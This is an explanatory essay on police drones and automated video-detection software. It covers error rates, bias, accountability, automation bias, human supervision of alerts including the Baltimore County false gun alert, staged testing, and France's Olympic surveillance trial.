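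Supporters of automation reply that the fault is also easier to fix. Developers can log every alert, find the pattern and send a correction to the whole fleet, whereas human habits are hard to change. The passport officers are good evidence for this. Nearly all had taken a short training course, and they averaged almost nine years in the job, but they were no better than the public. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right.

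People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. Officers share training, stereotypes and radio messages. In the dispatch experiment, a single wrong message more than doubled the proportion of officers who shot.

The reply is convincing for faults that somebody notices and wants to fix. False alerts tend to come to light when officers reach the scene, but misses often don't. The owner may also want to keep the fault, as when British forces asked for a biased face-search setting back because it gave them more leads. And a correction comes too late for anyone already harmed. A force should therefore ask both how often the software errs on average and how many people a fault could affect before anyone could switch the software off.

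### The errors may fall on different people

A machine can make fewer mistakes overall and still leave some people worse off. Suppose police check 1,000 people from each of two groups. Officers wrongly flag 20 in each group, or 40 in total. A machine wrongly flags 5 in the first group and 25 in the second, or 30 in total. The second group is worse off, and its members may not care that the first group has gained. The gaps between Black, Asian and white people in the British face-search tests were far larger than this.

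Human errors are unequal too. *Wielding a gun* reports that people are more likely to wrongly think someone is holding a gun if that person is Black or Muslim than if they are white. If a machine reduced mistakes for everyone, and most for the people who now suffer most from them, reducing inequality would be a reason to use it. A machine's bias is also easier to measure than an officer's, because a tester can run the same program on thousands of pictures of people from each group, and no officer would look at that many.

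That reply shows only that testers have to compare machines with people for each group and each kind of error. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, participants in a shooting task were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, but race made no difference to how often they shot unarmed men. A tester who counted only shootings of unarmed people would have found no bias.

A lower average error rate can't justify using a machine that errs less often for one group but more often for another, and the people who would bear the new errors have a strong claim to a say in the decision. This objection largely disappears if the machine errs less often for every group.

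### A machine cannot answer for a mistake

An officer who stops the wrong person can explain why, apologise, lose their job or go to prison, but software can do none of this. Someone who has spent a night in a cell because of a false alert may want an answer from somebody, and hearing that the error rate has fallen is little comfort.

Courts also judge officers by a standard written for people. Baldwin and colleagues explain that American and Canadian courts ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and allow for officers sometimes having to decide in a split second. This allowance makes sense for a frightened person at a door, but much less for a program or the company that had months to test it. So even if software made as many errors as officers do, there would be a case for excusing fewer of the software's errors.

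The reply is that every machine depends on decisions people made. Somebody wrote the program, a police chief bought it, and a member of staff chose the threshold. A law can make one of them liable, and a stored recording with a log of the software's scores may be better evidence of why a mistake happened than an officer's memory. Attempts to hold officers to account often fail, so a clear rule about who pays and who resigns could be an improvement.

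I don't think a lower error rate settles the matter if the vendor can blame the pilot for trusting an alert and the pilot can blame the vendor for sending it.

RAND listed liability among the questions that might not be settled before self-driving cars are in use, and police drones raise it too. A police force should name the person responsible for its drones before the first flight, because once something has gone wrong, everyone involved will have a reason to blame someone else.

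### What a fair comparison requires

In 2017 Kalra and Groves knew of no accepted way to tell whether a self-driving car was safer than a human driver. Police drones present much the same problem, but the studies of human error suggest some conditions for a fair test.

To compare their error rates fairly, people and software should handle the same calls. If the software takes the easy calls and passes the rest to pilots, the pilots' error rate will rise even though none of them has got worse. Weapons and wanted people should also be as common in those calls as they are in real police work.

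The pilot and the software should also have the same information, including video of the same quality. In the dispatch experiment, one message raised the share of officers who shot an unarmed man from 6% to 62%, so a test that gave the caller's description to only one of them would mostly measure the value of the description. Time also matters. The passport officers had ten seconds for each face, and the forensic examiners had three months for the whole test. If a drone pilot would have five seconds on a real call, the test should allow five.

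Finally, the test should measure the person and the software working together as they would on a real shift. The high combined scores in both face-matching studies came from averaging two separate judgments. Nobody saw the machine's answer before giving their own, whereas police staff usually see the alert first. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, showed people a simulated algorithm's answers while they matched faces. This improved their accuracy, but the average person with the algorithm still did worse than the algorithm alone. Only a fairly skilled subgroup gained in the way the averaging studies would suggest.

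A facial recognition system can lose much of its accuracy when people review the software's matches. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested people on lists of possible matches that commercial software had picked from passport photographs. Participants made a mistake on about half of the lists, and passport officers who did this work every day were no better than students. The paper suggests halving the software's benchmark score to estimate how the whole system would perform in those conditions, so a system using software that scored 96% by itself would score about 48%.

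## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's errors?

In face-matching tests, people who saw a program's answers did worse, on average, than the program alone. Even so, the usual answer to worries about automated policing is a human check. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a Maryland school mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police searched the student. The superintendent later explained that the software looks for certain features "and then humans have to verify them", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

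### Four ways to keep a person in charge

A person can do the task instead of software, as the Dallas pilots do when they interpret the video. This takes their full attention for the whole flight, but they always know what is happening, so they don't have to catch up when something goes wrong.

A person can instead approve each step before it happens, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In Orlando, software flags emergency calls and staff choose whether to launch a drone. Each approval needs only brief attention, but the reviewer has to think properly every time, even if the last 50 alerts were false. Someone who only reviews alerts can reject false ones but will never see a gun that the software failed to flag. To catch such misses, the reviewer also has to watch the video, which is the work the force bought the software to avoid.

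In a third arrangement, the software acts unless a person intervenes, as when software flies several drones and one pilot oversees them. The pilot usually has little to do, but when there is a problem, they have to notice it, understand it and act before anyone gets hurt. The pilot of the police drone that fell in West Bridgford had nine seconds between the first warning and the propulsion error. A pilot across town watching a different drone might have spent most of that time finding the right screen.

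Finally, staff can review recordings and logs after the flight. They can take their time and may find recurring faults, but they can't undo a wrongful stop. They will find what the software missed only if they also check footage in which it flagged nothing.

A promise that "a human stays in control" could describe any of these arrangements, and one flight may combine several. Software might fly the route while a pilot stands ready to intervene and an officer approves each number-plate alert. A council should therefore ask what the person does in each task.

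### An experiment with unreliable alarms

In the early 2000s, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens of the University of Illinois ran a series of experiments on how people fly a drone when its alarms are unreliable. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, inspected them through its camera and looked for small camouflaged objects on the way. The pilots also had to watch a set of gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

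One group watched the gauges without help, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers described as 60% reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would happen.

When the pilots were only flying, every group caught every failure. The table shows the results for failures that occurred while they were inspecting something.

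| Alarm | Failures detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11 seconds |
| Always right | 100% | 5 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 15 seconds |

Busy pilots with either unreliable alarm did worse than pilots with no alarm at all. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the pilots were students watching gauges, not police officers interpreting video. But the drop is strikingly large, especially for the alarm that missed only one failure in ten. Pilots with that alarm usually got the warning they needed and still failed to act on it in time.

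Eye-tracking helps explain why. The paper distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms reduced compliance. Busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm that was often false, compared with 4.5 seconds after one that was always right. Once they looked, they also spent longer checking whether the failure was real.

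Pilots relied less on an alarm that could miss problems. Those who knew the alarm might stay silent spent about 19% of their viewing time on the gauges when they weren't busy, compared with 6% for those with the perfect alarm. They also seemed to spot fewer camouflaged objects (61%, against 82%), though the differences in spotting between groups could be due to chance.

Wickens and colleagues estimated from earlier work that automation stops being useful below roughly 70% reliability. The cut-off may be different for police software, but pilots using a gun detector with frequent false alerts could respond more slowly to a real gun than they would without it.

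### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. London officers may have shown this bias when they held Thompson after a false face-recognition alert, despite his identity documents.

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, reviews the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He too cites London police officers who trusted face matches too much. He finds that neither training people to be sceptical nor showing them explanations of the algorithm's output reliably solves the problem.

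Better software can make this bias worse. About one in every 180 alerts from the Met's live face recognition is now false. An officer who has seen a hundred correct alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and will probably check it less carefully. Officers also become less attentive when alerts are rare, because few people can concentrate on an uneventful screen for hours. A low error rate is still worth having, but a force shouldn't assume that its staff will catch the few errors that remain.

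Sometimes the reviewer can't see enough to disagree with the software. If a drone films from 120 metres without zoom, a handgun is about three pixels wide. A reviewer who gets that image with a red box and the word "gun" has little evidence except the label. The software's confidence score doesn't help much, because the same program calculates it from the same three pixels. The reviewer needs independent evidence, such as a closer view, a second angle or the original emergency call.

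### Police staff using AI on video

Recent evidence from police work mostly covers what staff think of these tools. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses a general-purpose AI model to find incidents in video from patrol robots. These robots drive on the ground, but reviewing their video is much the same as reviewing drone footage.

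The researchers first tested the tool on 20 recorded patrols in which actors staged incidents on a campus. They divided the video into 30-second segments. The tool flagged 66% of the segments that contained an incident, and 47% of its alerts were correct. It was built on Google's Gemini 2.0, which found only 36% of the incidents when used alone, though 70% of its alerts were correct. The researchers accepted more false alerts to miss fewer incidents.

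The reviewer's job would be much harder on a real patrol. Actors had staged the incidents, so nearly a third of the segments contained one. The published totals imply that the tool also flagged about 35% of the segments in which nothing happened. If only 1 segment in 100 contained an incident, a seven-hour patrol would produce about 350 alerts, about 7 of them correct. Newer models would probably do better, but a false-alert rate measured on staged video can't show how many alerts a quiet street would produce.

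Nine police professionals from five departments in Virginia then used the tool for 75 to 120 minutes each. They looked for a fight on a bridge, sorted one shift's alerts into real and false, and searched for suspects from witnesses' descriptions. Six of the nine said they could dismiss many false alerts "at a glance", because each came with a still image and a short explanation. They also treated the alerts as starting points, since the tool tended to miss incidents that were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the picture, as many incidents filmed by a drone at night would be.

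More worryingly, one detective said he would check low-confidence alerts carefully, but when confidence was high he could "rely more on the detection and just validate". The confidence level was an estimate produced by the model itself. If the model gives a wrong detection a high confidence level, a reviewer who works this way will check it least carefully, even though careful checking matters most in those cases.

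The study had no comparison group and didn't report how many of the tool's errors the nine professionals caught. It's therefore very little evidence that police can correct such a tool, though it's decent evidence that they find one useful.

### One pilot, several drones

The FAA now lets some police forces, including Las Vegas, have one pilot oversee several drones at once. EFF notes that FAA rules used to require a person to fly each police drone to the scene by hand. The FAA's job is to keep aircraft from hitting each other or falling on people, so its approval doesn't mean that anyone has checked whether one pilot can make sense of several video feeds.

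Researchers usually study fading attention by having people watch for a single rare signal. But an operator watching several drones has to switch between different subtasks while software helps with some of them, as Wohleber (2019) points out in *Vigilance and Automation*. After each switch, the operator has to work out again where the drone is, who is in the picture and what has changed.

Problems can also overlap. Suppose each drone needs the pilot's full attention for a fifth of its flight, at random moments. With two drones, both will need it at once 4% of the time. With four, at least two will need it at once 18% of the time. The moments may not be random, because a storm or a failed mobile network can affect all four drones at once, and a shooting may lead the force to send several to the same place. The safe number of drones therefore depends on the worst few minutes of a shift, which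 an average workload figure doesn't show.

Alerts add to the supervisor's workload. If the software in the study by Zhou and colleagues ran on four live drone feeds, the pilot would get a false alert about every 18 seconds. Zhou and colleagues claim that the tool can let one operator supervise several robots effectively, but their participants reviewed recordings and didn't have to control anything. The students in Wickens's experiment had only one drone, and those with unreliable alarms still missed about half of the failures that occurred while they were busy (58% with the alarm prone to false alerts and 42% with the one prone to misses).

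The case for letting one pilot supervise several drones is stronger when most of the drones aren't doing much. A drone that software is flying home needs little watching unless it develops a fault, but three drones hovering over three arguments all need watching at once. A sensible rule would limit how many drones one pilot may have at live scenes, and a force could set a higher limit for the total in the air.

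### The Baltimore County false alarm

The Maryland school case involved a camera, recognition software, human reviewers and armed police, but no drone. Baltimore County's schools use software from a company called Omnilert to look for guns in images from thousands of cameras. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained school safety staff review every alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Principals and others also get the alerts, but only for awareness.

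On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School was waiting for a lift home after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged the bag as a possible gun with 90% confidence, according to the students' later lawsuit, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises. The lawsuit says the company's monitoring staff then looked at an image and approved the alert.

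The alert went out for review at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police sergeant had looked at it and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, and police found no gun. The lawsuit says that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the student and three friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

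The principal seems not to have known about the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found*, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture, which could cause someone to overlook the text message cancelling it. But in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation, and he asks why none of the ten police employees who got the alert told the officers on the road. The lawsuit also claims that those officers had the picture and didn't look at it before drawing their guns. The student told The Baltimore Banner that the image police showed him "looked like a bag of chips".

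The company's reviewers let the error through, but the schools' reviewers caught it within two minutes. That made no difference, because cancelling the alert only sent another message, and anyone who had received the first could still pass it to the police. Omnilert now rightly says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", but to ensure that, the system has to make a cancelled alert hard to act on.

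The principal's decision to act is also surprising. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* treats the rest as false positives. That may slightly overstate the number of errors, because an alert about a school police officer's own gun, for example, would be correct but need no response. Still, given the results of the drone experiment, one would expect a principal to respond slowly or not at all after so many harmless alerts. One likely explanation is that a principal would be blamed far more for ignoring a real gun than for calling the police about a snack, which could be defended as caution. Supervisors weigh the blame they might face as well as the evidence, and this can lead them to act on a doubtful alert.

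The four students sued the schools, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. They want a court to stop the schools from using the software until training and procedures improve, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. The court has not yet ruled.

### Does a human check excuse a bad tool?

Green thinks that promises of human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people generally can't do the job the policies give them, for the reasons above. The second, which follows from the first, is that promising a human check makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the screen, who didn't choose the software, and the agency and the vendor can say that their system worked.

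The Baltimore County incident partly fits this description. Omnilert said that its system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent said much the same. They argued that the software is supposed to flag anything that might be a gun and let people decide whether it is one. On that view, almost no false alert could count as a software failure. But it would be unfair to blame the whole incident on the software, because the principal did make a mistake and a better gun detector would not have made anyone read the cancellation message.

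The reply to Green is that people seem to be decent supervisors when they have time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse. He himself discusses Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives risk scores to reports of child neglect and abuse. Staff there, who could check the score against the report itself, overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The three officials in Baltimore County also did their part well. Even the student pilots with bad alarms caught every failure when they weren't busy.

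Those conditions are expensive, and a force that buys automation to save staff time will be tempted to cut them. Green said in 2025 that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green*, University of Michigan website). If the checks require one attentive pilot per drone, the force loses most of the staff time it hoped to save.

Green proposes that agencies be required to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This demand is fair, and defenders of oversight should accept it. A force could mix known errors into a pilot's ordinary alerts during an exercise and count how many the pilot catches. If software produces 100 false gun alerts a year and pilots catch 90% of them, they will pass 10 on to officers. If pilots catch half, they will pass on 50. The force should also count how many real guns the pilots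 wrongly dismiss, since a pilot who rejected every alert would catch all the false ones.

### Measures that help supervisors

The best-supported measure is to have people judge the scene before they see the machine's answer. In the face-matching studies, the highest scores came from combining two separate judgments. A drone pilot could say what a man is holding before seeing the software's label. If the two differ, the pilot would zoom in or tell the officers that nobody is sure. This takes a few seconds and works only when the pilot is already watching the scene, so it wouldn't suit a search through hours of video.

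Forces should also limit how much a pilot has to handle at once. Wickens's students failed when an alarm came during another demanding task, so a pilot who is talking officers through an armed incident shouldn't also be clearing number-plate alerts from another drone. If nobody else can take the less urgent alerts, they should wait.

An alarm that is wrong too often may be worse than none, and a police force should be willing to switch it off. Raising the alarm's threshold doesn't always solve the problem, because the students also did badly with an alarm that missed most failures. If no setting gives acceptable results, the pilot should do that task unaided.

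A still image with each alert probably helps, since most of the Virginia professionals said it let them reject false alerts quickly. The image needs to be sharp enough for a supervisor to reach a different conclusion from the software's, and the original video should be one click away.

The evidence for changing who receives alerts is weaker, because it comes mainly from one incident, but these changes are cheap. Maryland's inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people get alerts, use a single app so that everyone sees them in the same format, and hold training twice a year. The schools said that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but had no attendance records to prove it. Training may not cure automation bias, but it can teach principals whom to call. A drone programme could similarly send each alert to one reviewer, who passes it on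 only after checking it. If the reviewer later cancels the alert, the cancellation should appear on the dispatch screen of every officer already on the way, and the pilot should also announce it over the radio.

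## What would staged testing involve?

In staged testing, a police force widens an automated drone's role step by step, and each step depends on the results of the one before. Ben Green wants agencies to show that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and supporters of staged testing would apply the same demand to everything else the drone does. They think that deploying drones now would expose people to errors nobody has measured, and that under a ban those errors would be no better understood in five years.

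Staged testing starts small, as most police pilot programs do, but someone also writes down, before each step begins, which results would end that step.

### Six stages

The sequence in the table below is a synthesis rather than a published standard, but parts of it have precedents. CJTTEC's brief advises American departments to choose their measures of success before launching a drone programme, and says that some departments began with a single launch site. In the Netherlands, provisional rules in late 2020 allowed limited, non-operational tests of face recognition. Rules for operational use, which set ten criteria for approving a request, followed only in January 2023, according to the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), a French report that includes a survey of other countries.

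| Stage | Question | Measure | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Would the software have been right on past calls? | False alerts and misses in cases with known outcomes | Both rates are within limits set beforehand | No threshold gives an acceptable mix of errors |
| Closed range | Does the system fail safely? | Results of staged faults and staged scenes | Every fallback works, and pilots catch planted errors | A dangerous fault returns after a fix |
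| Shadow mode | How often does it err on live calls here? | Its decisions, compared with what officers found | Error rates hold in bad weather and on busy nights | Errors are far more common than on recorded data |
| Supervised trial in one district | Does it improve results? | Difference from a comparison group | The main outcome improves and harm doesn't rise | It seriously injures someone, or shows no benefit by the end date |
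| Limited role | Do the results last in routine work? | The same errors, plus complaints and workload | Results stay within the limits for a year | Results leave the limits and a fix fails |
| Wider role with monitoring | Do the results hold in new places and after updates? | Regular audits by district and software version | Each new district passes its own check | A district or a new version fails its audit |

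In shadow mode, the software runs on live data while nobody acts on its output, so staff can count its errors before they affect anyone.

A force that stops a stage can go back to the previous one, or drop one task and keep the others, without ending the project. In 2024, Paris police dropped a software function meant to spot people who had fallen over. During set-up it confused people with any object of a similar size, so the police never used it in live operations.

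### Launching a drone on a gunshot alert

Suppose a city already lets its drone pilots respond to gunshot alerts, and now wants the drone to take off without waiting for a pilot. Denver's gunshot detector, for example, produced about 320 alerts a month, and officers found shell casings at 26% of them. The pass marks below are invented, and a real city would have to choose its own.

The cheapest test uses old records. Analysts calculate how much sooner an automated drone would have left for each alert over the past year. If pilots already launch within 20 seconds, automation would save little time and the city can stop testing. The analysts should also check the address attached to each alert, because Roanoke's installers put 30 detectors in the wrong places. To estimate misses, they can count the shootings reported by callers or hospitals that produced no alert. This leaves out unreported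 shots, so the true miss rate may be higher.

On a closed range, staff can fire guns and set off fireworks near test microphones. They can also cause faults by cutting the radio link, sending a mistyped address, or sending 40 alerts in a minute, as might happen at midnight on New Year's Eve. The drone should refuse to launch when a simulated helicopter is in its path.

If software will also label what the drone films, actors can stand on the range holding guns, phones and tools. During a year-long trial of camera software at Willesden Green station on the London Underground, which ended in September 2023, police showed weapons to the cameras outside opening hours to train the software to recognise them. A test needs different weapons from the ones used in training, or it will mostly measure how well the software recognises weapons it has already been shown. Testers should tell the pilots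 that there has been gunfire before showing them the video, because pilots on a real call would be expecting a gun.

In shadow mode, the software receives live alerts and records when it would have launched a drone, but it can't open the dock. Pilots work as usual and don't see its decisions. After three months at Denver's rate, the city would have about 970 alerts, enough to estimate the share with casings to within about three percentage points. Those months should include a holiday with fireworks. The city might move to the next stage if officers found evidence of gunfire at 20% or more of the places where the software would have sent a drone, and if fewer than 1 launch in 100 would have gone to the wrong street. Shadow mode tests only the decision to launch, since no drone flies and there is no video to judge.

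The supervised trial then covers one district. The software launches a drone on a random half of the alerts, and a pilot decides whether to launch one on the other half, as before. A pilot watches every flight and can call the drone back. This design measures the effect of adding automation to an existing drone programme, whereas San Francisco's Trial Phoenix would measure the effect of giving a patrol a drone. The main outcome could be the share of alerts at which police find shell casings, a witness or an injured person.

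Suppose the share rises from 26% with pilot launches to 36% with automatic launches. The trial would need about 330 alerts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A district with a fifth of Denver's alerts would take about ten months to produce them. If the true rise were only five points, the trial would take more than three years, so the city should decide in advance how small a benefit is worth looking for. It should end the trial early if a drone seriously injures someone, or if officers search more than an agreed number of people who turn out to be unconnected to a shooting.

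If the trial succeeds, automatic launches could become routine in that district for the kinds of alert that gave the best results. The rule Denver's police use to decide which alerts to attend would be a sensible filter to try. The drone could also keep its camera pointed at the horizon until it arrives, so that it films fewer back gardens on flights to false alarms such as fireworks. Permission would lapse after a year unless the results were still good.

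The city would then add districts one at a time. Each would begin with a few weeks of shadow mode, because buildings reflect sound differently and some neighbourhoods have more fireworks. If the share of launches with evidence of gunfire fell below the limit in one district, pilots there would go back to deciding when to launch.

### How many clean flights are enough?

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each flight has a probability *p* of failing, the probability of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That probability falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean flights, with 95% confidence:

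**upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n**

After 25,000 flights without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 8,300. One crash among those flights would raise this upper limit to about 1 in 5,300, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The rule can also be used to calculate how much testing a particular claim needs.

| Claim | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| The software misses fewer than 1 in 20 guns at a given distance and in given light | 60 staged guns |
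| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 launches go to the wrong address | 3,000 launches |
| The drone crashes less than once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 flight hours |
| The drone kills less than one person per million hours | 3 million flight hours |

A force could do the test with 60 guns in a day, although it would need another 60 for each distance and lighting condition. No force could do the last test, because even all the police forces in England and Wales together, at roughly 27,500 hours a year, would need about 109 years without a death to complete it.

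Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. They concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. They called for other methods, such as simulation, and for rules that can change as evidence accumulates, because some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

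Drone engineers can cut the flight hours needed by testing the parts of the risk separately. The small drone in the earlier suburban example would meet the target of one death per million hours if it failed less than once in 32,500 hours. Showing this takes about 100,000 hours without a failure, rather than 3 million, and several large programmes could fly that many together. But the estimate then relies on the other numbers in the risk formula, such as the area struck, and an error in any of them would make it wrong.

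The rule of 3/*n* also holds only if future flights are like the test flights. If all 25,000 took place in dry weather, they provide very little evidence about flights in sleet.

Comparative trials have the same problem with rare harms. Suppose police use serious force on 1 gunshot call in 1,000, and an automatic launch would halve this. A trial would need about 94,000 alerts to detect that difference, which would take 24 years even if it used every alert in Denver. A one-district trial therefore can't show whether automatic launches prevent police shootings. It can show how often the drone finds something useful and how often it sends officers after the wrong person, and an argument about shootings would have to be based on those results.

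A few hundred cases are enough to measure errors that are common and easy to correct. For errors that kill people, the evidence has to include engineering tests, and most of the direct evidence will come only after the system is in wide use. Monitoring therefore belongs in the final stage, because a police force that stops recording failures when the trial ends will never learn how often the rare ones happen.

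### France's Olympic experiment

France has run one of the most fully documented trials of police video software. A law of May 2023 let police and transport security staff use the software at sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. It could look for eight things, including a weapon, an abandoned object, a person in a forbidden area and an overcrowded space, but the law banned face recognition. The law also allowed the software to use drone video, but the interior ministry decided against this, according to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025). Police did send drones to check alerts from the fixed cameras at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic venue near Paris, and the evaluation committee thought this made the software more effective.

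Before each operation, staff ran the software in real conditions without acting on its output. This resembled shadow mode, but the aim was to adjust the settings rather than count errors. The trial period was short. RATP, the Paris transport operator, had ten days before the Olympics and none before the Paralympics. Operators had adjusted their settings in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Games caused so many errors that they temporarily switched some cameras off. At the Gare du Nord, the software mistook puddles for abandoned objects.

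RATP's results during the Olympics show why a force needs more than one measure of success.

| Event | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts that staff considered useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| Overcrowding | 346 | 12% | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 78% | 2 |

Most of the alerts about forbidden areas were correct, but fewer than 1 in 100 were useful. The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes technical false alerts, in which the software misidentifies what is in the picture, from operational ones, in which it correctly reports something that doesn't matter, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks. If a drone flew to a police firing range because it detected real gunfire, it would be responding to an operational false alert, which could be prevented with a map of firing ranges but not with better recognition.

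The trial's biggest gap was in counting misses, because operators rarely checked the video for events the software hadn't flagged. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample, and also wanted staff to stage events, such as by leaving a bag on a platform. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols crossing a closed area. The police could easily have checked whether it had missed any others, but they did so only after the committee asked, and found that there had been only two patrols.

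RATP set the software to report only very fast crowd movements, and it reported none during the Olympics. This avoided false alerts but left no evidence about whether the software could detect a stampede. The Paris police kept no error statistics during the Olympics, saying officers weren't yet used to the software.

The Games were also a poor place to measure benefits, because so many officers were present that they usually saw trouble for themselves. The Paris police made one intervention because of the software, and the national railway, SNCF, made seven. A city that wants to use drones where there are few patrols should test them there rather than at a heavily policed festival.

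Cannes provides the best argument for repeating a stage. During the film festival in May 2024, its software, from a different company, raised 37,194 alarms. None of the 25,639 that staff checked required sending an officer. The town then chose lower cameras, raised the alarm threshold and worked more closely with the supplier. By the Christmas market there were fewer alerts, and they made more sense to staff, though there were still many errors. Officers went to the funfair after one weapon alert and found a blunt sword that somebody had won as a prize.

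The committee had an independent chair and included members of parliament, outside experts and representatives of the services using the software. It reported the failures frankly. But each operator chose its own measures, apparently without an agreed pass mark. The committee concluded that the trial couldn't support a general judgment of such software, and said that whether to continue was a political choice outside its remit.

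### Pilots without a way to fail

The Los Angeles Police Department ran its drone pilot from 16 July 2025 to 13 August 2026 and set up a permanent drone unit the day it ended. The department says on its web page that the pilot "achieved its objectives and demonstrated a positive impact on public safety". The objectives listed there include shorter response times and safer officers, but the page gives no target for either. It also mentions no outside evaluator, no comparison group and no result that would have led the department to stop. The pilot may well have gone as well as the department claims, but its stated aim was to find out whether the drones were feasible, and 13 months of flying can show that without showing that they made anyone safer.

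Ohio's two-year pilot has a similar weakness. The state's transport department chose SkyfireAI, a company that runs drone programmes for cities, to manage every phase. Police Magazine's *Ohio’s Statewide Drone First Responder Program to Take Flight* (2025) says the pilot will evaluate the drones, but also that it "will demonstrate how drones can become a trusted, life-saving tool". The company's chief executive called the programme "the blueprint" before it had begun. SkyfireAI will gain business if other states copy Ohio, so it shouldn't be the only judge of the results.

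The FAA's BEYOND programme, which began in 2020, had a narrower purpose. State, local and tribal governments worked with drone companies on flights beyond the pilot's sight, and the FAA collected data to help it write general rules. This is a reasonable way for a regulator to learn about flying, but the programme didn't test police work, so it isn't evidence that sending a drone leads to better decisions on the ground.

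New York's 2024 subway trial of weapons scanners shows the risk of relying on a seller's evidence. The scanners came from Evolv, which had promised "weapons-free zones". In an annex to the French report, Lequesne, a member of the committee, writes that an official evaluation was favourable but later tests and incidents cast doubt on it, particularly for knives. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued Evolv over deceptive claims, and the case ended in an order against the company in November 2024.

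The same annex estimates the scanners' "false negatives" at 85% and says that they slowed passengers down. A false negative is a weapon the scanner misses, which wouldn't delay anyone, so the figure probably refers to false alarms. If experts can confuse the two in an evaluation, a city should define every measure in words before a trial starts.

### Objections to staged testing

France's trial supports the complaint that pilots rarely end. In April 2023, before it had started, the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023) called it a "pseudo-experiment". In February 2025, the Sénat praised it as a genuine experiment but found the results too limited to justify either keeping or dropping the software. It recommended an extension, as did a report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house.

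Parliament then extended the trial twice. A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics reopened it for two years, according to Public Sénat's *JO 2030*. In August 2026 another law extended it to the end of 2030 and added buildings and other public places at particular risk, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026). Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie, a senator who had co-written a report on the original law, accused the government of making the software permanent in disguise. The interior minister replied that it was "an indispensable tool" and only helped human operators, as Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports. The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the August law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a campaign group's critical account. The Council limited permits for permanently threatened sites to three months, but the authorities can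 renew them.

A trial needs a pass mark as well as an end date, because otherwise weak results can always justify more testing. A city could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that an inconclusive trial counts as a failure, unless the evaluators can name the missing evidence and explain how an extension would supply it. France could have defended an extension to count misses, but adding new kinds of places before anyone has counted the misses is harder to defend. Some trials do end, though. The New Orleans police advised against a long contract for gunshot detectors after a disappointing trial.

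Another objection is that the public never agreed to take part. A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but somebody walking under a drone can't opt out and may not know a trial is happening. In France, operators put up posters near the cameras, but the evaluation committee found the posters too easy to miss, and nobody held public meetings. The Paris police published one permit five days after the surveillance began. France's data protection authority warned in 2019 that experiments shouldn't be a way of getting people used to intrusive surveillance.

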